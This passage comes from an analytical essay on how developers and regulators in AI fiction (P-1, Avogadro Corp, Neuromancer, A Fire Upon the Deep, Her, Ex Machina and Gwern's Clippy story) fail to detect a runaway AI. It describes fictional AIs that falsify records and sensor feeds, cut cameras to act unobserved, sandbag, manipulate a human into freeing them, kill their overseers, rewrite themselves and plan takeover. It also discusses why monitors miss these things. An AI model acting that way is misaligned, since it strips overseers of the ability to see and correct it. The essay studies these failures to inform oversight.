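In both novels, a programmer deceives the people who control the computers before his program deceives anyone, for the petty reason that he does not want to lose access. But only Gregory explicitly teaches his program to hide. David tells ELOPe to make the project succeed, and because the executives would cancel the project if they understood it, ELOPe has to keep them ignorant. David's case is more worrying because a developer could give a system such a goal without noticing that it required secrecy.

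The human deception also limits who can raise the alarm. Gregory and David each know something that would have made the signs easy to interpret, but neither can share it without confessing. Forbin, by contrast, could report what he saw to the President within minutes. David cannot explain to his managers why the new servers are suspicious without telling them about the directive, and for a while he doesn't want to, because he is getting what he wanted.

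### What the accounts can reveal

Ryan and Hertling make nearly opposite assumptions about record-keeping. The operators in *P-1* rely on usage reports from their own computers, which P-1 controls. Checking the storage directly might not help either, because if an operator ran a job that needed all of a machine's memory, P-1 would follow its original rule and free the memory, and the operator would find nothing wrong. P-1 takes up an enormous amount of storage in total, but the loss is divided among thousands of owners who have no reason to add up each other's losses.

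ELOPe takes its servers from a single company by getting people to approve them. This makes each step look legitimate, but it also leaves records of transfers and orders. Avogadro's weakness is that nobody adds them up until Gene does.

Gene's method of detection is the easiest in these first four stories to imagine in a real company. He doesn't need to understand AI or get any cooperation from the program, because equipment comes from suppliers and other departments that keep their own records of what they handed over. Burke's discovery is believable too, but it depends on P-1 choosing to approach one of the few sites guarded well enough to detect it.

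Gene's method has serious limits, though. A printout is only as accurate as the data it was printed from, so a program that falsified entries from the start, as P-1 does, could deceive him on paper too. He also checks the records only after the servers have moved. And those records show where resources went, but not what ELOPe can do with them. An auditor who found 5,000 misdirected servers would sensibly suspect fraud by an employee, and would be partly right here. Gene needs Mike's suspicions and David's knowledge of the directive to work out that a program is rewriting the company's mail.

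The auditor would also miss a program that became more capable without using more equipment. Gary demanded that kind of improvement in his ultimatum. If David and Mike had found a way to run ELOPe on a fraction of its servers, they would have met the deadline. The same servers could then have run a far more powerful program, and Gene would have found no unusual purchases.

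## Neuromancer and A Fire Upon the Deep: precautions that fail

Nobody in *The Adolescence of P-1* or *Avogadro Corp* has prepared for a program that grows without permission. In *Neuromancer* (Gibson, 1984), an international police force exists to prevent such growth, but it fails. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vinge, 1992) opens with researchers who have heard of whole races destroyed by experiments like theirs and resolve to be careful, but their precautions also fail.

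### The Turing Registry

In Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the Turing Registry keeps a list of AIs, and its agents police them. Case, the hero and a professional hacker, learns how this works from the Flatline, the recorded personality of a dead hacker. The Flatline says that every AI ever built has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". An AI may work hard at permitted tasks, he explains, but Turing will wipe it the nanosecond it starts working out how to make itself smarter.

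Wintermute, the AI at the centre of the plot, has limited Swiss citizenship and a mainframe in Berne, but a family company called Tessier-Ashpool owns its hardware and original software. Hardwired limits keep Wintermute from becoming more intelligent and separate it from the company's other AI, Neuromancer, whose mainframe is in Rio de Janeiro.

The Registry acts when an AI tries to improve itself, whereas the reporting rule in Gwern Branwen's Clippy story depends on how much computing power a developer uses. Self-improvement is closer to the real danger but much harder to observe, and Gibson never explains how the Registry would detect it. The Flatline cannot think how anyone would distinguish a move by the parent company from one the AI makes on its own.

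Case runs into this problem when a package arrives containing a Chinese military virus that can break an AI's defences. He traces the sender, a Frankfurt firm, to an owner in Berne and, three steps later, to Tessier-Ashpool. The trace is correct, but it ends at a company and does not show whether a person or a machine placed the order.

### Hiring people to break the locks

Wintermute cannot free itself. Its builders made it unable to know the password that would release it, even if someone told it the word. A person has to speak the word to a jewelled mechanical head in the Villa Straylight, the family's home on the space station Freeside, while someone else breaks through the software defences.

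The head stands in a room with a mechanical lock. Taciuch notes in *Neuromancer Part 4*, a university course handout, that Wintermute can open only digital locks. The family's taste for antiques therefore delays it longer than most of the villa's electronics do. Twenty years before the story, Wintermute watched through the villa's security systems as somebody lost the key. It had an eight-year-old boy leave the key in a drawer, then killed him so that nobody would find it.

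For everything else it needs adults. It begins with Corto, a ruined soldier in a French hospital, and speaks to him through a small computer until it has built a new personality, Armitage, on top of his obsessions. Armitage recruits Molly, a bodyguard, and Case, and pays a clinic to repair Case's damaged nervous system. To keep Case obedient, Armitage has the surgeons plant slowly dissolving sacs in Case's blood vessels. The sacs hold the toxin that originally damaged his nerves, and if they open he will again be unable to break into computers.

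Molly pays a street gang to find out who is behind Armitage and learns that it is Wintermute. Case doesn't believe it. "Those things aren't allowed any autonomy," he says, and he assumes the parent company is giving the orders. He knows about the rule, so he discounts evidence that an AI has broken it. Once he and Molly accept the truth, they carry on with the job. The people in the best position to report Wintermute are criminals who work for it, and Case will lose his livelihood again if Wintermute stops cooperating.

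### What the agents have worked out

Three Turing agents, Michèle, Roland and Pierre, are waiting in Case's hotel room when he comes back one morning. They arrest him for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". Michèle's explanation of how they found him shows good detective work.

The agents' investigation began with the wealth of a clinic owner in Chiba. The process his clinic used on Case was so advanced that he applied for seven basic patents, and he now controls three major medical research consortiums. This is unusual for a backstreet surgeon, and Michèle thinks it may have been Wintermute's first mistake. The agents traced Case to the American east coast, lost him, and found him again as he was leaving for Istanbul. Working backwards, they connected him to a deadly riot at Sense/Net, a media company.

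Case had used the riot as cover to steal the Flatline's recording from Sense/Net's library. He had altered the library's memory to show that someone had removed the recording a month earlier on an executive's order. When the agents asked Sense/Net to take an inventory, the company found that the recording was missing. As with Gene's printed accounts in *Avogadro Corp*, a separate check exposed what the altered record hid.

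By the time of the arrest, the agents have worked out much of what the conspirators did, but not what they will do next. They know that Armitage is Corto and that Wintermute is involved, and they say Armitage is also in custody. They are still asking where Molly is, and Roland finds it odd that a burglar could do the job without knowing his target.

The Turing police also treat the matter as a crime, and want to take Case to Geneva to testify at the AI's trial. Gibson does not explain why they leave Wintermute running in the meantime, but the trial suggests that the law requires proof before anyone can wipe an AI. If so, the Flatline's claim that Turing would wipe an AI the nanosecond it started making itself smarter looks like hacker folklore, and Wintermute can use the time Turing needs to gather evidence and witnesses.

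When Case asks whether the station's own security force should be present, Roland replies that the Registry's treaties give its agents a great deal of flexibility. The agents then walk Case through a park and across a bridge. Wintermute uses a pilotless aircraft to kill Pierre and sweep Michèle off the bridge, and a gardening robot to kill Roland. Case had noticed one of these aircraft the night before and wondered whether the computer directing them was in the Villa Straylight, but nothing suggests that the agents had considered this possibility.

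The Flatline expects more agents to arrive in force, but they would need time. The break-in starts at once and takes only hours, and the virus is so new that nobody detects it. Wintermute merges with Neuromancer, and the combined intelligence erases all evidence of the crime by altering Turing's records, which it could not have done if they were kept on paper.

At least two later writers have borrowed the idea. A law article, *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a real "Turing Registry" to compensate people injured by the unpredictable acts of AI, because traditional lawsuits depend on showing what caused an injury. That registry would pay for damage after it happened, so it would not have stopped Wintermute. The Watershed's *Turing Police* compares Gibson's police with present-day schemes that sort AI models into regulatory tiers. It argues that the boundaries between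 tiers are unstable because developers routinely push models past their tier by combining them or adding software around them. Gibson's Registry has the same weakness, since it lists two AIs, each held to its own limits, and the danger comes from joining them.

### Owners who are barely paying attention

Marie-France Tessier, who commissioned the two AIs, wanted them to make the company's decisions while her family lived in a kind of symbiosis with them. Her husband, Ashpool, could not accept this and strangled her. Case concludes that she had built into Wintermute the compulsion to unite with Neuromancer. Its growth was therefore her secret plan, and after her death it became a hidden danger to her heirs, because she had never explained it to them. The merged intelligence says that even she could not have imagined what it would be like.

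Ashpool has spent the past thirty years frozen, and nobody is really running the company. Its computers detect a problem, wake him and tell him that the family's "intelligences are mad". He promises to deal with it, but twenty hours later Molly finds him drugged and in the middle of killing himself. One of his heirs, 8Jean, is away in Melbourne. That leaves 3Jane, who as a child heard voices in the company's computers and took them for ghosts. One was Wintermute, which helped her sabotage her father's freezer. She realises that Turing would object to what is happening, but she is bored and eventually gives up the word.

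The warning from the company's computers is the best piece of detection in the novel, but it reaches only a suicidal old man, and nobody at Tessier-Ashpool passes it on to Turing. The company also has no outside investors to ask questions, since nobody has traded its shares on the open market for more than a century.

### The High Lab

*A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the 1993 Hugo Award. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes its setting as a galaxy where the laws of physics limit intelligence by region. Only limited AI is possible around Earth. AIs can be superhuman further out, in the Beyond, and intelligence tends towards the godlike past that, in the Transcend.

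In the prologue, a small group from a human civilisation called Straumli Realm has settled with their families just past the edge of the Beyond, on a barren planet where an archive has lain untouched for perhaps five billion years. They plan to spend one to five years at their settlement, the High Lab, writing their own protocols by hand, skimming only the top of the archive and learning a secret or two that will make their people rich. They read the archive with computers they trust, brought from home. For now they avoid linking to the wider network, in case one of the godlike intelligences that Vinge calls Powers seizes what they have found.

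These are sensible rules for handling something that might be dangerous, and the researchers have reason to think they are enough, because the archive is a library, not a living creature, and contains no running programs.

The archive does contain instructions, and the researchers follow them. They build a local network faster than anything at home, then expand and modify it according to further instructions. Unlike Merrinoe's staff in *The Invisible Boy*, who took advice from a computer they already had, these researchers build the computer itself on the archive's advice. Having no outside link protects them from intruders, but not from the danger they are building themselves.

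Vinge later published the notes he had written to himself in the manuscript alongside the text. In one, he wrote that an early reader wanted him to change "recipes" to "instructions", and his answer was "NO". He gives no reason, but "recipes" suits people who can follow every step without knowing why it works.

### Every camera and every message

After about a year the network passes the human level, "almost without the humans realizing". By then the trusted computers have become "simply front ends" to the machines that the recipes described. The researchers still use their familiar equipment, but the new machines do the computing. Checking a result on an old computer would prove nothing, because the new network would supply that answer too.

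The intelligence in the network also falsifies what the researchers see and hear from elsewhere. One character expects it to feed them lies "on every camera, in every message from home". If they asked experts on Straum for a second opinion, the intelligence could forge the reply.

A visitor might have noticed the difference, but no supply ship has come for six months. Early on, the archive had suggested stopping the ships as a safety precaution, which the narrator calls "a ruse to enable the Trap". The suggestion must have sounded prudent, since fewer ships mean fewer ways for a contaminant to spread. But it also kept away the last people who could have compared the messages with what was happening at home.

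Beside this passage Vinge left himself a note to check the six months against his chronology. The mind in the network is only three days old when the reader first hears of it, so the ruse is much older than the mind it protects, and whatever wrote the archive must have planned the ruse. P-1 likewise hid on Gregory's instructions before it understood anything.

Gibson uses the same trick on a small scale. When Case needs to enter the Villa Straylight, Wintermute puts a false picture of 8Jean on the dock attendant's monitor, and the attendant opens the door. He learns the truth as soon as he walks into the room, but the people at the High Lab have no similar way to check for themselves.

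Two researchers, Sjana and Arne, nevertheless become suspicious. Vinge tells this part through small copies of their minds that are hiding in the network. The copies were made a few weeks earlier, when the researchers started running programs of that kind. They watch the real Sjana and Arne meet in an airless tunnel far from any human equipment, touching helmets, presumably to talk without radio. The copies assume that the network hears every word anyway, "if only by the dust at their feet".

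Sjana and Arne are right to distrust their instruments, but they can't get away from them. Other researchers come to share their fears, put their children into coldsleep aboard a freighter, and disguise the work in their planning software as preparations for departure. The intelligence sees through this but lets them continue, because it is not quite ready and the humans are still of some use.

### From a year to ten seconds

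The pace increases enormously during the prologue. The researchers work for about a year with no crisis. The mind then grows for some days, with each hour longer for it than all the time before. When something alarms it into finishing early, five or ten seconds bring more change than ten thousand years of human civilisation. Taken literally, that is at least thirty billion times the human rate.

The AI becomes alarmed when it searches the humans' oldest and slowest network and finds an inventory showing that someone loaded a single data container onto their armed frigate a hundred hours earlier. Sense/Net's inventory exposed Case's theft in much the same way, but here the humans are the ones with something to hide.

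The frigate has already taken off, with most of its sensors shut down so that nothing can reach its computers through them. But the crew cannot ignore the sensor that reports faults in the star drive. The new Power shines a laser on it and enters through a back door it installed while the ship was on the ground. The frigate is destroyed, but the slow freighter carrying the children escapes. According to Surf Wiki, Sjana and Arne survive the flight, but inhabitants of the planet where they land kill them. A distress signal from their ship eventually reaches Relay, a major information provider, so people elsewhere hear of the disaster, but too late to help anyone at the High Lab.

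The Power has also been fooled. When it later examines itself, it finds blind spots that something other than the humans installed from the beginning. Countermeasure, a second product of the archive, had been growing on the same machines. Vinge decides in a note that the Power must not yet know Countermeasure escaped. Reading every instrument at the High Lab did not help the Power, because its ability to inspect itself was faulty.

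According to another note, the refugees leave at the moment of the Power's birth in this version of the prologue, but not in an earlier one. Making the escape coincide with the takeoff was therefore a storytelling choice, and it is poor evidence of how long Vinge thought real developers would have.

### What Vinge expected outside fiction

Vinge's own list of his work, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first published piece on the subject to January 1983. He presented his best-known statement, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the year after the novel appeared. He uses "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over the direction of progress and our existing models of the future stop working.

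Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He did not calculate these figures but argued by analogy. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them in the world, and he argued that machines running such tests much faster than people would open a similar gap.

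In the essay, Vinge writes that the triggering event will probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagines them protesting that all their previous models were catatonic and that they were only adjusting some parameters. In that case, earlier tests would have given no warning even if no system had deceived anyone, because the earlier systems really could do nothing.

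He did expect warning signs in society at large. Machines would take over more and more skilled jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, he says, a new idea could take decades to spread, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allows that he might be losing his imagination. If no singularity were coming, he expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

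Signs like these develop over years. The public could see from them that a singularity was getting closer, though a laboratory could not use them to predict that today's experiment would start it. The essay is more hopeful in this respect than the prologue, in which the High Lab gets even less warning because its researchers dig up a finished design instead of approaching one step by step.

Vinge's essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" is not hopeful about precautions. It asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Three years for him would be about a minute and a half for the masters. In A Fire Upon the Deep, the archive's suggestion to stop the supply ships is advice of this sort. But the argument assumes that the masters act on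 what they hear. The High Lab might have lasted longer if its researchers had treated every helpful suggestion as suspect.

Vinge thought laws would fail as well. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. The law is more effective in Gibson's novel. Marie-France commissioned Wintermute before Ashpool's thirty-year sleep, and its limits have held ever since. They eventually fail because of a secret that the AI's own founder built in, not because of a rival country.

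### An outside regulator and inside researchers

Turing's evidence is trustworthy because it comes from places that Wintermute does not control, including patent filings and Sense/Net's shelves. But it arrives slowly, and it concerns Wintermute's accomplices more than Wintermute itself. The agents learn that an AI is paying for a conspiracy but not what that AI can do, and they die because they underestimate its reach. They needed information from inside Tessier-Ashpool. If the company's computers had alerted a Turing inspector instead of waking Ashpool, the Registry would have been warned before Case began the break-in.

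The High Lab's researchers work very closely with their system, but everything they know about it comes through the system. More cameras and tests would only have given them more false readings. They needed an outside witness. A ship's captain with recent news could have exposed the deception by mentioning a letter that nobody at the lab had received. A regular inspection might also have worked if the inspectors had brought their own instruments and, unlike the Turing agents, had not relied on local machines for their safety.

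An inspector would also have had to visit early, because once the mind existed, the researchers had days at most to act, and it was already reading their plans. For most of the preceding year, they could probably have switched the network off without a struggle. But an inspector arriving then would have found a very fast network that its builders could not explain, and no hostile intelligence.

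## Her and Ex Machina: a company that never appears and a developer who tests

In *Her* (2013), written and directed by Spike Jonze, a software company's customers learn about most of an AI's takeoff as it happens, because the AI tells them. In *Ex Machina* (2014), written and directed by Alex Garland, a developer expects the AI he created to deceive people and has built a test around that expectation.

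### A consciousness for sale

In the screenplay *Her* (Jonze, 2011), Theodore Twombly buys OS ONE, the first artificially intelligent operating system. Its maker, Elements Software, appears only twice, first in a subway station advertisement and then when its installer asks Theodore a few questions, including one about his mother. Nobody from the company speaks to him after that.

In *Her*, Elements advertises its product with the line "It's not just an operating system, it's a consciousness." Theodore's system names herself Samantha after reading a book of 180,000 names in two hundredths of a second. In their first conversation, she tells him that she grows through experience and is evolving in every moment. The company is therefore selling a system that is meant to grow, and it probably misjudges how far that growth will go. But the film never gives an employee's opinion, so the company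 could instead know about the takeoff and keep it secret.

Sci-fi Interfaces' *OS1 as a product* (2014) considers whether the company, Elements, meant customers to fall in love as part of "a dastardly plan to get users hooked". The review calls this unlikely, since the advertisements don't promise love and one system rebuffs a customer who keeps flirting with it. According to the review, Elements most likely gave Samantha far more general intelligence than her job needed. That would also make her hard to test, because checking whether she can sort email reveals little about what else she can do.

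### What Theodore sees

On the first evening, Samantha goes through several thousand old emails and picks out 86 worth keeping. She soon tells Theodore that she is "becoming much more than what they programmed" and that this excites her. She composes music and joins a book club on physics. She also says that she wants to learn everything about everything, and Theodore, who has just begun a romance with her, replies that he wants that for her too. BPSI's *An Off the Couch Discussion of the Film Her (2013)*, by a group of psychoanalysts, describes her remark as a warning in retrospect.

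Samantha starts to act without asking Theodore. She submits her favourites among his letters to a publisher in his name, and he finds out when the publisher accepts them. Impersonating him in business correspondence goes well beyond her instructions, but he is delighted because the letters will become a book.

Later, at a cabin in the mountains, Samantha introduces Theodore to a "hyper-intelligent" version of Alan Watts, a philosopher who died in the 1970s. A group of the operating systems built it from his writings. The article *"Disembedded Buddhism" in a Techno-Global Cosmology* explains that they want him to guide them through the rapid expansion of their consciousness. Samantha says she is changing faster now and finds it unsettling. She and Watts have been holding a few dozen conversations at once, and she asks whether Theodore minds if they continue "post-verbally". He hears tones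 and static, disconnects, and goes for a walk. Colossus and Guardian also moved on to a language that people could not follow, but Forbin's staff were at least trying to read it.

One day Theodore's phone and office computer both report that they cannot find the operating system. He runs through the city in a panic until Samantha calls. She had shut down to install an upgrade that she and other systems wrote, which lets them compute without relying on matter. She had emailed him about it. He asks for the first time whether she talks to anyone else while she is talking to him. She is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641. Movie Mistakes also gives the figure of 8,316 in its dialogue from the released film. Soon all the systems leave for a place that she says would be hard to explain.

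Samantha is the first to notice the takeoff, and she keeps telling Theodore about it. She holds back the numbers until he asks, but nothing in the screenplay suggests her answers are false. SF Encyclopedia leaves more room for doubt, saying that she shows enough regret "to fool or convince" the people close to her.

Theodore interprets each sign of Samantha's growth as news about their relationship. He sees her 8,316 simultaneous conversations as a kind of infidelity, but they are also the film's best measure of her ability, since they show that one system can do the work of thousands. He reports none of this to Elements, and he has no obvious reason to complain until she disappears.

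Other customers have seen other signs. A woman who works with Theodore's friend Amy is dating a system that belongs to somebody else, so the systems are evidently free to form attachments beyond their owners. Theodore has also read an article saying that romances with the systems are statistically rare, so somebody must be collecting figures on how they behave. But the figures he hears about cover romances, not what the systems can do.

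### What Elements would have to overlook

Jonze is vague about where Samantha runs. If she runs on the company's servers and Elements has budgeted for one conversation per customer, holding more than 8,000 at once would take thousands of times the expected computing power. The bill would quickly reveal the change, as the misdirected servers did in *Avogadro Corp*.

However, Theodore installs Samantha from a box, and his disks whirr as she starts up, so she may run on his own machine. In that case Elements would have no computing bill to check. But a home computer could hardly support thousands of conversations unless the systems were borrowing capacity from other machines, as P-1 does, or had made themselves far more efficient, which even an auditor like Gene would miss.

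The upgrade is harder to explain. A software company normally decides which version of its product customers run, so Elements must have either let the systems rewrite themselves or failed to prevent it. If the others in Samantha's group shut down at the same time, the company's support staff would have received many identical complaints. Once the systems no longer needed ordinary hardware, the load on it should have fallen while customers kept chatting as before, which should have puzzled any engineer who looked.

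Privacy could explain why nobody at Elements reads what customers say to their systems, but not why nobody counts the messages the systems send to one another. Counting them wouldn't require reading them, and the company would have seen the traffic grow before the first upgrade.

The staff may have noticed all this and decided to leave a popular product alone. Sci-fi Interfaces argues that at the first inkling of a real AI, the research department should have called in a "roboethicist, not a marketer". One of the site's readers replied that they couldn't imagine a modern software company doing so. Or the staff may have noticed and found that they could do nothing. Film Stories argues that *Her* is about people, not technology, and Jonze doesn't need a scene at Elements to tell a love story, so the company's silence is weak evidence of how he thought a real company would behave.

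### The announced test and the real one

Nathan Bateman, who founded the world's most popular search engine, watches his system closely. He keeps Ava, a robot with a woman's face, behind glass and under cameras in the research facility where he lives in the Alaskan wilderness. He brings in Caleb Smith, a programmer from his company, to examine her for a week. Caleb believes he has won a staff competition.

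In the screenplay posted on Hugging Face, Nathan restricts Caleb, his examiner, from the start. Caleb has to sign a non-disclosure agreement that gives Nathan unlimited access to audit his data, and his keycard does not let him use the telephone. When Caleb asks how Ava's language system works, Nathan says he wants a beer and a conversation, not a seminar.

Nathan announces a Turing test, in which a machine passes if the person talking to it cannot tell it is a machine. Caleb objects that the examiner isn't supposed to see the machine. Nathan replies that Ava would pass easily if he hid her, so the real test is to show Caleb that she is a robot and see whether he still feels she is conscious. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who advised Garland, calls this the "Garland test" and praises the line as an important philosophical point.

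The next morning, Caleb also objects that testing Ava by conversation is like testing a chess computer only by playing chess, which shows whether it makes good moves but not whether it knows what chess is. Nathan tells him to ease up on the textbook approach and asks how Ava feels about him.

Nathan eventually admits that he has been testing whether Ava can use Caleb to escape, which would require her to understand another mind well enough to manipulate it. Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)* describes Caleb as the rat in the maze, though he believes he is the observer.

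Scientific American describes the penalty for failing the test as an "existential firmware upgrade" and says Ava seems to know about it. According to *Ex Machina (film)*, Caleb learns that Nathan intends to upgrade her and delete her memory, including her conversations with him. If Nathan means to do this whatever her result, she can save herself only by escaping.

### The power cuts

On the second day, Ava begins using the sessions for her own ends. The power fails in the middle of a slightly stilted conversation, shutting off the cameras. The blankness leaves her eyes, and she warns Caleb that Nathan is not his friend and that he shouldn't trust anything Nathan says. When the power returns, she resumes her earlier posture and talks about books and art as if the conversation had never stopped.

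Ava later tells Caleb that she causes the power cuts herself. She behaves differently when she thinks nobody is recording, and researchers now look for this behavior in real models. The change in her eyes suggests that some of her awkwardness on camera is an act. If so, she is sandbagging, though the screenplay leaves this unclear.

Nathan could have seen several signs. The power fails every day despite an expensive generator, and one failure interrupts a session. When Ava rests her hand on a charging plate one night, the lights dim almost imperceptibly. At dinner Nathan blames the men who installed the generator and says he can't call them back because there is too much classified material in the house. He may only be pretending to believe this explanation, because he then asks Caleb what happened while the cameras were off, and Caleb says nothing did.

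That lie already counts as a result in Nathan's test. Caleb has known Ava for two days and is hiding from his employer what she said. If Nathan could check Caleb's story, he would know that Ava had begun to win Caleb over, and he could stop the experiment while the doors were still locked.

### A recording that comes too late

Nathan checks with a battery-powered camera, which keeps recording during a power cut and lets him watch Ava and Caleb make a plan. According to a Santa Fe Institute course on the film, Caleb will get Nathan drunk and reprogram the security system so that the doors open in a power failure, and then Ava will cut the power.

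Normally the doors lock when the power fails. Nathan told Caleb on the first night that otherwise anyone could open the building by cutting off the electricity. This is a sensible precaution against burglars, but Ava can cause power failures herself. Changing a few lines of code so that the doors unlock instead would let her out.

Nathan learns from the hidden camera that Caleb is the accomplice and what he intends to do, and he tells Caleb that Ava has only pretended to like him. Nathan would only have to stay sober to defeat the plan as he heard it. But Caleb had suspected that Nathan was watching them during the power cuts, and he had already changed the code on an earlier night, when Nathan passed out and Caleb took his keycard. The recording of their conversation is accurate, but it leads Nathan to expect something that Caleb has already done. In the screenplay, Caleb had also found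 a camera behind his bathroom mirror, so he had good reason to assume there were others.

Ava cuts the power and the doors open. Kyoko, a silent android servant, stabs Nathan, and Ava finishes killing him. By the end, according to SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Ex Machina*, Nathan and Kyoko are dead, Ava has escaped, and Caleb is locked inside the compound.

Nathan was largely right about what Ava could do. He wanted to know whether she could persuade a person to free her, and she could. But passing the test and escaping began the same way, and only a lock separated them. Nathan invited Caleb, the person she was most likely to recruit, to stay in the house, then drank himself unconscious near him. He also misjudged Kyoko. He told Caleb that she knew no English and called her a "firewall against leaks", and he never considered that she might turn on him.

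If Nathan had read a record of changes to the door program before relying on the locks, he would have seen what the camera missed. A sober colleague might also have caught it. BAFTA's essay on the film calls Nathan "self-deluding" and "unbearably conceited", and he has arranged his life so that nobody can correct him. Even the pilot who flies in his guests has never met him. To warn anyone outside, Caleb would have had to break his agreement and find a working telephone, and he confides only in Ava.

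### What researchers and critics found plausible

Shanahan read the script when it was about 95 per cent finished. He thought it felt right to someone working in the field and corrected only a few phrases. But he said that in 2017 nobody knew how to make anything as intelligent as Ava, so the film had to turn to science fiction for her. He added that films favour human-like machines with bodies because they make good stories, while real AI might reach human-level ability without resembling people.

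Shanahan also wanted Garland to cut Ava's private smile as she leaves, because it seemed too human, but Garland kept it. The published script, by contrast, includes a direction to show the world through Ava's eyes, as waveforms and facial recognition data, and to make it seem utterly alien. The filmmakers tried this in an early cut and dropped it. Shanahan thought it would have reopened the question of how alien she is. It would also have warned viewers about Nathan's method of asking Caleb how he feels, since Caleb is responding to a face that Nathan designed.

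*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, names *Ex Machina* among the films with "subtler and more rational AIs" than those in stories of robot uprisings. Eden argues that the real danger comes from indifference rather than malevolence. Ava fits that description when she leaves Caleb behind, even though he has helped her and poses no threat.

*Her* has come to seem more realistic. The critical essay *Her (2013, dir. Spike Jonze)* reads Samantha as an extension of the software people used when the film came out, and Film Stories finds her recognisably similar to today's chatbots. However, the linguist Emily Bender says in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) that current tools share little more than a name with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. The article includes Samantha among its examples of such machines.

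In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says he expects machine intelligence to keep developing unevenly, so there may never be a single moment when it crosses a threshold. Samantha, by contrast, improves at everything together, from physics to love, which gives even an inattentive customer many chances to notice. If a real system became superhuman at programming but remained an ordinary conversationalist, someone like Theodore could talk to it every day and see no change.

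## Gwern's Clippy story: a training run nobody is watching

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, depicts a training run that nobody is watching. Unlike Nathan Bateman, who watches his AI through cameras, the developer starts the run, goes out to bars in San Francisco and sleeps through the most important hours.

Gwern set out to imagine a fast takeoff using only machine-learning methods and effects that researchers already knew in 2022, and linked to the relevant papers. The headings mark the time elapsed, from "1 Second" to "1 Century". Within the first day, MoogleBook, the fictional company where the developer works, loses its chance to catch the system.

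### Under the reporting limit

The first sign is that a few of the developer's earlier runs did strangely well. A reviewer of his latest paper therefore wants to know how much his results vary from run to run. The developer thinks the concern is silly and starts another run only to satisfy the reviewer.

His program, HQU, searches for better ways to learn by generating learning programs, testing them on a huge range of games and other tasks, and giving more computing power to those that earn the most reward. Most runs fail. The runs are also small by MoogleBook's standards, so they fall outside the Taipei Entente, an agreement that requires developers to report any run of 50,000 petaflop-days or more.

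A petaflop-day is the work a computer does in 24 hours at one petaflop, or 10^15 calculations per second. That is about 8.64 × 10^19 calculations, so the limit is about 4.3 × 10^24 calculations. A developer could reach it with 50,000 such computers in a day or 500 in a hundred days.

The limit is a response to an earlier disaster, the FluttershAI incident, which apparently took more than 75,000 petaflop-days. It is set a third below that figure, but once training methods improve enough to get the same result with two-thirds of the computing power, developers can build another FluttershAI without telling anyone. The narrator remarks that nobody cares whether they already can. The limit also doesn't count the computing power earlier systems used to help produce HQU's datasets and settings, which may be far more than HQU's own run uses.

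Some real reporting rules also use computing power as a trigger, since a developer can estimate it before training starts. In the story, the researcher has a reason to keep his run below the reporting threshold: a reportable run needs a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, so he would miss the deadline for answering his reviewer. Unlike the programmers in *The Adolescence of P-1* and *Avogadro Corp*, he is not breaking any rule. A board might have approved the run if he had asked, because it would have seen a modest experiment of a kind that usually fails.

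### A small bump at three in the morning

Within an hour, HQU makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the improvements compound. The narrator suggests several causes, including a lucky constant, an accidental bug fix and a faulty chip, but doesn't settle on one. Then, at 3 a.m. Pacific Time, HQU suddenly "groks" a set of tasks. Researchers use this word when a model that has only memorised its training examples learns the rule behind them.

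Nobody is watching the charts, and Gwern adds that watching them would have made no difference. The charts show HQU's overall reward and how well it predicts text and other data, averaged across everything it is learning. The change appears as a small bump that doesn't stand out from the usual variation.

Suppose that HQU trains on 200 equally weighted classes of task and fails one completely. If it then masters that class, its score there rises from 0 to 100 per cent, but the overall mean rises by only 100/200, or half a percentage point. If the mean normally moves by a whole point between measurements, nobody could pick out the change in the mean. A chart with a separate line for each class would show the jump. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) found that averages hide frequent jumps in real training too.

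Separate lines for each task might still not have shown what happens to HQU, because its training score on the tasks it groks is already perfect and those lines would have stayed at the top. The researcher would have needed test problems that HQU had never trained on, since a system that has only memorised answers would fail those until it learned the rule.

The researcher would also have needed to know what to test for. HQU gains the idea of itself as an agent in a world, which researchers believe would take a model at least a hundred times larger than any in existence. MoogleBook's European division has found that such abilities can emerge under a much wider range of conditions, but he hasn't read its preprint because the company's divisions hear about each other's work from Twitter.

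Interpretability tools, which translate a network's internal activity into concepts people understand, would not have settled the matter. With HQU they "sort of… give up", returning concepts that look sensible but leaving much of the activity unexplained. The amount left unexplained is a warning, but someone who read only the list of concepts would think they understood the system.

### HQU decides that it may be Clippy

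One of HQU's tasks is to predict the next word in text from the web. MoogleBook has removed passages containing politically sensitive terms, but apparently not those containing "paperclip". So HQU reads an old page about an AI that seems safe until it makes a treacherous turn and pursues some arbitrary goal, such as manufacturing paperclips. The AI is called Clippy, like the animated paperclip that once offered help in Microsoft Office.

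To predict Clippy's next words, HQU has to imagine being Clippy, and it notices that Clippy's situation matches its own. It assigns a probability of 0.001 per cent to really being Clippy. Later it imagines Clippy's story ending with Clippy in control of the computers that set its reward, and calculates that this would bring far more reward than HQU has ever received.

Even a tiny chance of such a reward affects HQU's choices. It begins to favour actions Clippy would take, such as learning to break into computers. It then treats this shift as further evidence that it is Clippy, so its estimate of that probability climbs to 0.1 per cent and keeps rising. HQU gets the role and the plan from the web page, and adopts them because of the possible reward.

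Around this time the researcher wakes up, afraid he set something up wrong. He tells himself nobody will blame him for a wasted run and goes back to sleep.

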